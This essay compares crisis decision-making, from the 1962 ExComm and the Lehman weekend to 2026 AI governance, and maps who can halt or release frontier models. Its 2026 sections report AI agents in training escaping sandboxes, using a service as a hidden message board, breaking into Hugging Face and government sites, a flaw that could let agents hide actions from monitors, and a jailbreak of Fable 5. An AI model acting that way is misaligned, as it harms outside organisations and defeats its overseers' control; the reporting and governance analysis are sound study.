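The ExComm is hard to classify. Hermann, Stein and colleagues note in *Resolve, Accept or Avoid Effects of Group Conflict* that a decision may be a collective effort if a group is present throughout a leader's deliberations. Kennedy's advisers were present for most of his, but they could only advise, so on the 1989 definition Kennedy alone was the decision unit.

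### How often does a small group decide?

Hermann (1969) complained in *Crisis as situational variable* that most accounts of a crisis were of little use for understanding the next one. Counting cases should help, but there are few good counts.

Beasley and colleagues report on 65 decisions in 31 countries, most of them urgent. A predominant leader made the decision in 26 cases, a single group in 24 and a coalition in 15. They chose the cases partly to illustrate each type, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common each type is. The cases do show that a government can make urgent decisions through any of the three. In 54 of the 65 cases, the outcome analysts expected from the framework resembled what had happened. That is encouraging, but the same analysts, most of them graduate students, both applied the framework and compared its results with the history.

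The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, which covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, is the obvious place to look for a better estimate. For an earlier edition, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, list nearly seventy variables for each international crisis, including the trigger, the length, the level of violence and the number of states involved, but not how many people in each government made the decision. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* argues that researchers still need to code decision-making across many cases, and suggests adding the results to this dataset.

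The sample would still favour the thesis that crises move decisions into a small group, because Brecher and Wilkenfeld count something as a foreign policy crisis only if a state's highest-level decision-makers see a threat to basic values, limited time and a high probability of fighting. If a border commander defuses an incident before the capital hears of it, the data leave out one of the best examples of a decision that stayed local.

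### Groupthink

A small group may make bad decisions. The best-known explanation is Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, published in 1972. Janis argued that members of a close group under stress come to value agreement over a realistic look at their options. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and dismiss warnings from outside. His main example was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

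Janis used the missile crisis as his counterexample. Many of the advisers had also served Kennedy during the Bay of Pigs invasion eighteen months earlier, and Janis thought they did much better this time because Kennedy had changed how they worked. Kennedy encouraged them to challenge one another, brought in outside experts and stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. The comparison is appealing because so much else stayed the same, but Janis wrote before the tapes showed how hard those advisers had pressed Kennedy to refuse the missile trade.

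Psychologists tested groupthink on student groups in the 1970s and 1980s and found support for only part of the theory. Groups tended to suggest fewer alternatives when the leader pushed a preferred solution early. Closeness among members, which Janis had treated as a main cause, often made no difference, and some close groups shared information more freely than other groups. These findings suggest that the chair of a crisis committee may hear more alternatives by not pushing a preferred solution early, but they give little reason to expect a small group to fail because its members get on well.

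How open the group is to outside pressure may matter more. Beasley and colleagues describe earlier research on 25 countries, which found that closed decision units, whose members attended mainly to one another or to their leader, acted more aggressively and committed more resources, while units that listened to outsiders were more cautious and compromised more. Stress also does not always end in disaster. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, thought it remarkable that the United States and the Soviet Union had ended all their confrontations, including those over Berlin and Cuba, without a shooting war.

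### The Lehman weekend

The 2008 financial crisis produced a scene much like the fictional ones. On the evening of Friday 12 September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called the chiefs of Wall Street's largest firms to the New York Fed. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, was about to run out of money. Paulson told them the government would not pay for a rescue. They had until Asian markets opened on Sunday evening, New York time, to arrange one.

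The group did what it had met to do. Barclays, a British bank, was willing to buy most of Lehman but not its worst property assets, and by Sunday morning the other banks had tentatively agreed to help finance those. But Lehman's trading partners still needed someone to guarantee its obligations until the sale went through. Under British rules, Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could give such a guarantee, and that would take weeks. Britain's Financial Services Authority would not waive the requirement, and British ministers worried that their taxpayers would end up bearing the risk. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

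The people in the building could not save the bank on their own, even if they all agreed. Under the 1989 definition, the decision unit for a sale to Barclays was a coalition that included a regulator in London and shareholders who didn't know they were involved.

Another reading is that the Americans did decide. Officials later said that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to lend Lehman what it needed. The economist Laurence Ball and other critics argue that Lehman had enough collateral for a loan, and on the Tuesday the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. If the critics are right, the important choice was Washington's refusal to provide public money, and London's answer mattered only because of that earlier refusal. On either reading, the bank chiefs, who made up most of the meeting, could not settle the matter.

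### When the room decides

A small group is most likely to decide when it already controls everything its plan requires. Kennedy could order a blockade because he commanded the navy. The group also needs a deadline that is neither too short nor too long. If people have only minutes, as at Summerland, the crisis is over before a committee can meet. If they have weeks, agencies have time to fight over the response, and legislatures and courts may have time to step in. The ExComm's first six days fell between these extremes, and secrecy helped by keeping Congress, the allies and the press out of the argument.

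When others have to act before the group can, the group only approves what they have already done. This happened to the Dutch officials who approved police reinforcements after the event, and to the politicians who gathered after the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Captains of nearby ships had already improvised the rescue at sea, coordinated by the master of the biggest vessel. That left the policy centre to follow the news, deal with the press and manage the many volunteers.

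The group also has to ask outsiders when the plan needs their consent, skill or property. In these cases a short deadline gives outsiders more power, contrary to the centralisation thesis. With only a few hours left, a regulator in another country could end the Barclays plan by declining to make an exception. If there had been a month, Barclays could have held its vote, or the Americans could have looked for another buyer.

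## Who has the authority to stop or release a frontier AI model?

A company needs very little from outsiders to release a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence. It already has the model and owns or rents the computers that run it, and no American law requires it to get a licence first. A few executives can therefore release a model on their own. Stopping them is harder because the people who might do it are spread among boards, trustees, shareholders, employees and governments.

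### A release at OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests new models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

If a new OpenAI model reaches the High level for hacking, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards the release needs. Senior management can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Of these bodies, the advisory group is most like Kennedy's ExComm, since it can only advise. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published these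 rules.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the committee would be independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members then were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee. Management briefs the members on safety tests before a major release, and they can delay the release until management resolves their concerns. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release.

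But if management approves a model and the committee does nothing, the model is released. To stop a release, a few part-time directors would have to spot a problem in time, mostly from information that management had given them.

### A release at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) gives the final decision to two people: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff experts write a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. These two then decide whether the report is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, receive the report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it.

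If the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The policy calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis". The stricter check applies when the temptation to go ahead is greatest, because almost any company in a race can argue that stopping alone would achieve little. Its weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, which presumably includes judging whether the argument played a major role.

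Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so the board and the Trust may receive one well after a release. It must publish a separate analysis for any public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors. It has 30 days to publish one if it finds that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than earlier models. The argument about Agent-4 in *AI 2027* was entirely about internal use, and 30 days would have been a long time in that scenario.

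Other people can raise an alarm. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can complain about the Responsible Scaling Officer directly to a board member. Anthropic's April 2026 revision of the policy lets the Trust request an outside review and requires it to approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block a model. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the reports let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

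### Who can replace the people in charge

The board can change Anthropic's policy after consulting the Trust. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder business, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to cast them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but public shareholders cannot outvote the Trust or the founders.

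According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself and can only elect and remove directors, who would then have to act. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also expects the Trust to act as an ordinary good-governance body, with no special focus on AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

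The founders also have a lot of money at stake, since each holds more than 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. It had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to hold back a model for a few months, but a halt of several years would be much harder to afford.

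Meta has much less separation between the person who decides and the people who might object. Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman, and his special shares give him a majority of the votes. If his directors tried to stop a release, he could replace them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, but neither runs it. When a model at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reaches a dangerous level of ability, an internal governance body must find the model's safety case adequate before general release. Both companies have written safety rules, but the founders of each could ultimately install a board willing to change them.

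### The dismissal that lasted five days

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 tested the board's authority. The company was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors did not answer to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board, and he then resigned as president. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

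By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

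WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. But the directors alone were not the decision unit, because others could easily reverse their choice. They also needed the support of the staff, who could leave, and of Microsoft, which could hire the staff and supplied the computers they worked on.

The case shows less about what would happen if a board delayed a model, because WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Dismissing a popular leader also threatened the whole company when employees were hoping to sell shares at a high price. A delay of a few weeks would cost them much less, and some might welcome it. If a board stopped work for a year, however, its researchers could again move to a company that had not stopped.

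### What governments can order

The European Commission has the clearest power in the West to take a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

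If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. This limit can be low for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not have exceeded about $140 million. In 2027 the limit will be well over $1 billion, because its revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

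The Commission would normally have to gather evidence before ordering a withdrawal, and this would probably take weeks or months. The developer could then challenge the order in the EU's courts. Even a successful order would cover only Europe, so the developer could keep selling the model in America and using it in its own research.

China's government can intervene earlier. Since August 2023 its rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of generative AI service to the public. This is much closer to a licence than anything in American law. The rules cover only services offered to people in mainland China, so they do not stop a Chinese company from using a model internally.

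American export controls apply to what leaves the country. The Commerce Department can require a licence to sell advanced chips abroad, and it can act quickly by writing to a single company. In April 2025 it told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, but by July the administration had promised to grant the licences. Such controls can make it harder for a foreign rival to train its next model, but they don't stop an American company from releasing a model at home.

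The Defense Production Act seems narrower than its use in *AI 2027* suggests. It lets a president make companies put government orders first and direct materials, services and facilities towards national defence. It also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on that power to make developers report their largest training runs, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could perhaps slow a company's training by using the Act to claim its computing power for other work, but probably could not use the Act simply to forbid a release.

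A court could also intervene. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months. That was quick for a court, but a ruling that took as long would use up nearly all of OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027*.

State laws on frontier AI in the US mostly require transparency. California's, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's broadly similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws can expose a company that ignores its own rules, but they don't give a state official the power to approve or refuse a model.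 The federal government may try to overturn them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The accord and the task force

The federal government has preferred agreements with AI companies. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

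Each company promised four layers of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes them:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and keeps them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
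4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

The accord leaves the standards to the companies, which will meet regularly to agree on them. It doesn't create a government auditor or a common test. Nobody outside a company gains the power to hold back its model. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company's own board decides how to respond. The fourth layer changes little for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose boards already had safety committees.

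On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its main task is to write a report. Clayton said the group would have 120 days, which would run out in early February 2027 if counted from the announcement. It will review existing law and what Congress might do, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the documents released before its publication that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

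Under its reported charter, the group will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response using powers the government already has, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group may also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would meet one of the needs that RAND's players identified.

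Some members of the group do have authority of their own. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies and sue them for deceiving customers. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, is also a member and controls large contracts. The group could become important if it coordinated those powers in an emergency, much as the ExComm brought together officials who each ran part of the government. But its published tasks do not include such coordination, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff.

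On 25 September, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, Washington also announced a channel to Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to a wider dialogue too. RAND's players had asked for a private line like this. The channel might help each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither government can use it to give the other orders. On 29 September, according to Cybernews, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

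### One company or all of them

Almost all of these powers apply to a single company or a single market. If OpenAI's board holds back a model, Anthropic and Google can still release theirs. The Commission could in principle act against every developer that sells in Europe, but it would have to make a case against each one, and its decisions would apply only to their business in Europe.

In its own rules, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It drops the promise once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic reasons that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace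 of development. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but does not commit to it.

That reasoning is sound up to a point, but if every leading company uses it, none will stop first. Anthropic proposes that third parties judge the safety case of every relevant developer, ideally under national rules that countries try to keep consistent, but no such body exists. The companies that signed the accord, which include no Chinese developers, could try to agree on a pause among themselves, but jointly holding back products could expose them to antitrust action.

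Even governments acting together cannot control an open-weight model once it is released, as the European officials in RAND's exercise found. Governments have more influence over the next generation of models, because very few companies can make the chips needed to train them. Restricting chips could slow many developers at once, but it would take months or years to have much effect, so it could not stop a release planned for next week.

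| Body | What it may order | How fast | Who can block or undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's management | Release or delay of its own models | At once | The board and its safety committee |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A delay or halt to a release | Within days, if it has the facts | In practice, staff and investors might force a reversal |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Release or delay of its own models | At once | The board; the board and the Trust must approve some Risk Reports |
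| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replacement of most directors; outside reviews | Slower, because new directors must then act | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |
| Mark Zuckerberg at Meta | Release or delay of its own models | At once | The board on paper, but he can replace it |
| European Commission | Changes to a model, or its withdrawal from the EU; fines | Probably weeks or months | EU courts |
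| Chinese government | Assessment and registration before many public services launch | Before release | No independent body |
| US Commerce Department | Licences for exports such as advanced chips | At once, by letter | The president, Congress or the courts |
| US president, under the Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders; information from companies | Days | Congress or the courts |
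| California, and New York from 2027 | Published safety rules and incident reports; penalties | After a violation | Courts, or Congress by overriding state law |
| Signatories of the White House accord | Only what each company orders for itself | Each company decides | Any signatory can ignore it without legal penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing known; it advises the president | Report due after 120 days | The president |
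| US–China incident channel | Nothing; it carries information | Possibly within hours | Either government can stop using it |

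## How were the major AI decisions of 2026 made?

In 2026 companies and officials had to decide whether to withdraw models already in use, stop training runs or hold back a release, all choices that AI scenarios give to a committee. Where the record shows who decided, a small group made the decision for one company's models. Nobody made a similar decision for the whole industry. Some of the year's most serious events went on for weeks before anyone with authority treated them as a crisis.

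### The Pentagon's Friday deadline

The first of these disputes was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and it had a deadline set to the minute. They had been negotiating for months over how the military could use Anthropic's models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

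Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday to agree. Fortune (2026) reported that the deadline was 5:01 p.m. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials at the meeting made two main threats. They could declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using its models in Pentagon work, or invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software without the company's agreement.

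Amodei publicly refused a day before the deadline, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). On Friday President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Good Morning America's *Trump orders US government to cut ties with Anthropic* (2026). No American business had ever received that label. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open in mid-June.

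Anthropic had to answer the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models by a deadline, and it kept its limits. The Pentagon punished the company, which lost a customer, but the dispute remained unsettled. The penalty also depended on agencies and contractors, which had to stop using the models.

Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network. Hegseth could therefore drop one leading AI company and have the Pentagon buy from the others, an option the president in *AI 2027* lacks for most of the story.

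### One day in June

Of the year's major AI decisions, the government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June most resembled an ExComm meeting. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both were built on the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

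Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned the problem during a scheduled call with the White House about something else, and that officials there sent him to Bessent. Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

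Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out that Bessent had no direct responsibility for testing AI, but he became one of the central figures. On Friday morning, while travelling to Houston, he remotely joined a meeting that included Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Amodei then had three calls with a changing group of about half a dozen officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Cai and Haslett name eight officials who took part in the meeting or the calls. Trump is not among them, but Quartz (2026) reports that he personally authorised the restriction, so the president made the decision and a group of advisers met, as in 1962.

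The group moved much faster than Kennedy's. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

The order required government approval before any foreign national could use the models, inside or outside the United States. American rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in California, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. A US official told Axios that Amodei rang Lutnick when he realised what the letter meant, and that Lutnick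 replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

### What the officials knew

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence at the time. It later tested the jailbreak on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every other model that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

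Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but some outside experts agreed that the danger was small. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the Amazon researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending software. If she and Anthropic are right, the suspension did very little to limit what people could do, since anyone could get the same help elsewhere.

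The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. The NSA had wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, which the administration approved. The company then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the decision to China. On this account, Amazon's call gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that part of the government already favoured, and the decision formed over weeks rather than in a day.

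The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to avoid the order. A White House official told Politico that controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", in a remark quoted by the privacy association IAPP. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw. People close to Anthropic say the government gave no earlier warning that it saw a threat and no details when it demanded the shutdown. Officials said that when they first tried to reach Amodei, they heard he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false".

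Kennedy believed he would have chosen less prudently in October 1962 if he had been forced to act within the first day. The officials in June acted within about a day, on a technical question that specialists were still arguing over. Their haste was easier to excuse than a hasty air strike on Cuba would have been, because they could restore the models if they were wrong. But they had set the 90-minute deadline themselves, and they let it pass without acting for almost three hours. They could probably have taken another day to let Anthropic's engineers and the NSA examine the same evidence.

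### Eighteen days to undo it

Lifting the controls took far longer and involved many more people. On Saturday 13 June, Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy. The company also sent senior security researchers to Washington, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled.

Anthropic wanted to show that it had already dealt with the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, disagreed and asked for further changes. A US official told Axios that the heads of various agencies then gradually changed their minds. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

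When Trump imposed the controls, he acted as what the 1989 study of foreign policy decisions calls a predominant leader. The decision to lift them looked more like a coalition's, because several agencies could hold up approval by finding the fixes inadequate. Trump could presumably have overruled them, but nothing suggests that he tried.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Under other conditions in Lutnick's letter, reported by the technology news site 9to5Mac, the company had to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on how it would release future models.

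The episode had effects beyond Anthropic. An administration official had told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the government, which a person familiar with the matter called "a de-facto licensing regime". Within weeks OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was on hold while the company met officials daily for technical talks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to offer the model only to vetted partners. OpenAI had no access to the talks between Anthropic and the White House, so it could not copy whatever had satisfied the agencies.

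A decision about one company had thus slowed a second, through private talks and with no published standard that a third could have followed. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, was glad the controls had gone but saw in the episode "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", a criticism quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

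Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The European officials in RAND's exercise had asked for something similar when they couldn't agree whether they were in a crisis. With an accepted scale, officials and company engineers who receive a report like Amazon's could at least start from the same estimate of its importance.

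### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In the Fable 5 case, senior officials heard about a possible danger almost immediately and perhaps reacted too fast. At OpenAI that summer, the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

During May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. In many of the training tasks, the AI agents (copies of a model working by themselves) were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they found ways to get both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw signs of this in late May.

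On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service. But the people running the response did not know that the agents had been using the service as a message board, or understand what that meant, and testing resumed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for ways to pass a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

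Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests, and a day later they connected the agents to the attack. According to the programmer Simon Willison's timeline (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*), OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

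OpenAI started shutting down the tests less than a day after the alert, but about eight weeks after the first sighting in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The lost U-2 of October 1962 is a closer parallel than the ExComm's debates, because the Air Force was following that plane while McNamara knew nothing about it. A well-run committee of OpenAI's executives could not have helped in June, because nobody had told them about the problem.

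OpenAI has since moved some of the authority down to the staff on call. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, they are expected to pause the activity themselves unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Eventually it wants software to shut down dangerous activity without a human decision. American presidents delegated authority in a similar way when they authorised some commanders in advance to launch a nuclear counterattack.

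### Pausing, restarting and holding back

OpenAI still had to decide when its models were safe enough to train. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards for what it does) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, tests and product work continued. Experts told the magazine that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, so the delay to its research probably hurt it more.

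OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after introducing new security requirements, though it kept some smaller experiments on hold. No regulator had set those requirements or had to approve the restart. OpenAI could act without waiting for anyone, but the organisation that wanted to train the model also judged whether training was safe.

OpenAI's next flagship model, Astra, had no part in the Hugging Face attack, but on 7 August the company said it was slowing the model's release because of Astra's hacking abilities. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had already chosen the delay when it told officials, whereas in June officials had ordered a company to withdraw a model. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's experience that it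 was better to speak first, although it also had its own safety rules to follow.

A second training pause came in September. On 20 September, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. On 25 September, it announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) presents the pause in the context of these incidents, while later reports tie it to the research model. OpenAI may have paused training for both reasons.

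OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on 1 October, eleven days after finding the problem, and kept the models in training off the live internet. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, agents in training can still practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. The public heard about the restart on 23 October.

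METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's defences during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had resumed three weeks before the report. The outside reviewers could inform OpenAI's decision and embarrass the company if it chose badly, but they could not delay the restart.

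During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A planned launch is about the closest thing a company has to a natural deadline, so OpenAI's decision to shelve this one should count against the idea that commercial pressure always wins. But one cancelled launch is little evidence of what the company would do if a rival were about to release something better.

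### Anthropic's quieter halt

Anthropic also stopped some of its own work that summer, with much less attention. On 23 July it halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. A week later, according to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an Anthropic post from the end of August, says the company had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

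The halt began two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic may have been responding to the admission, perhaps by checking its own records, or it may already have been investigating.

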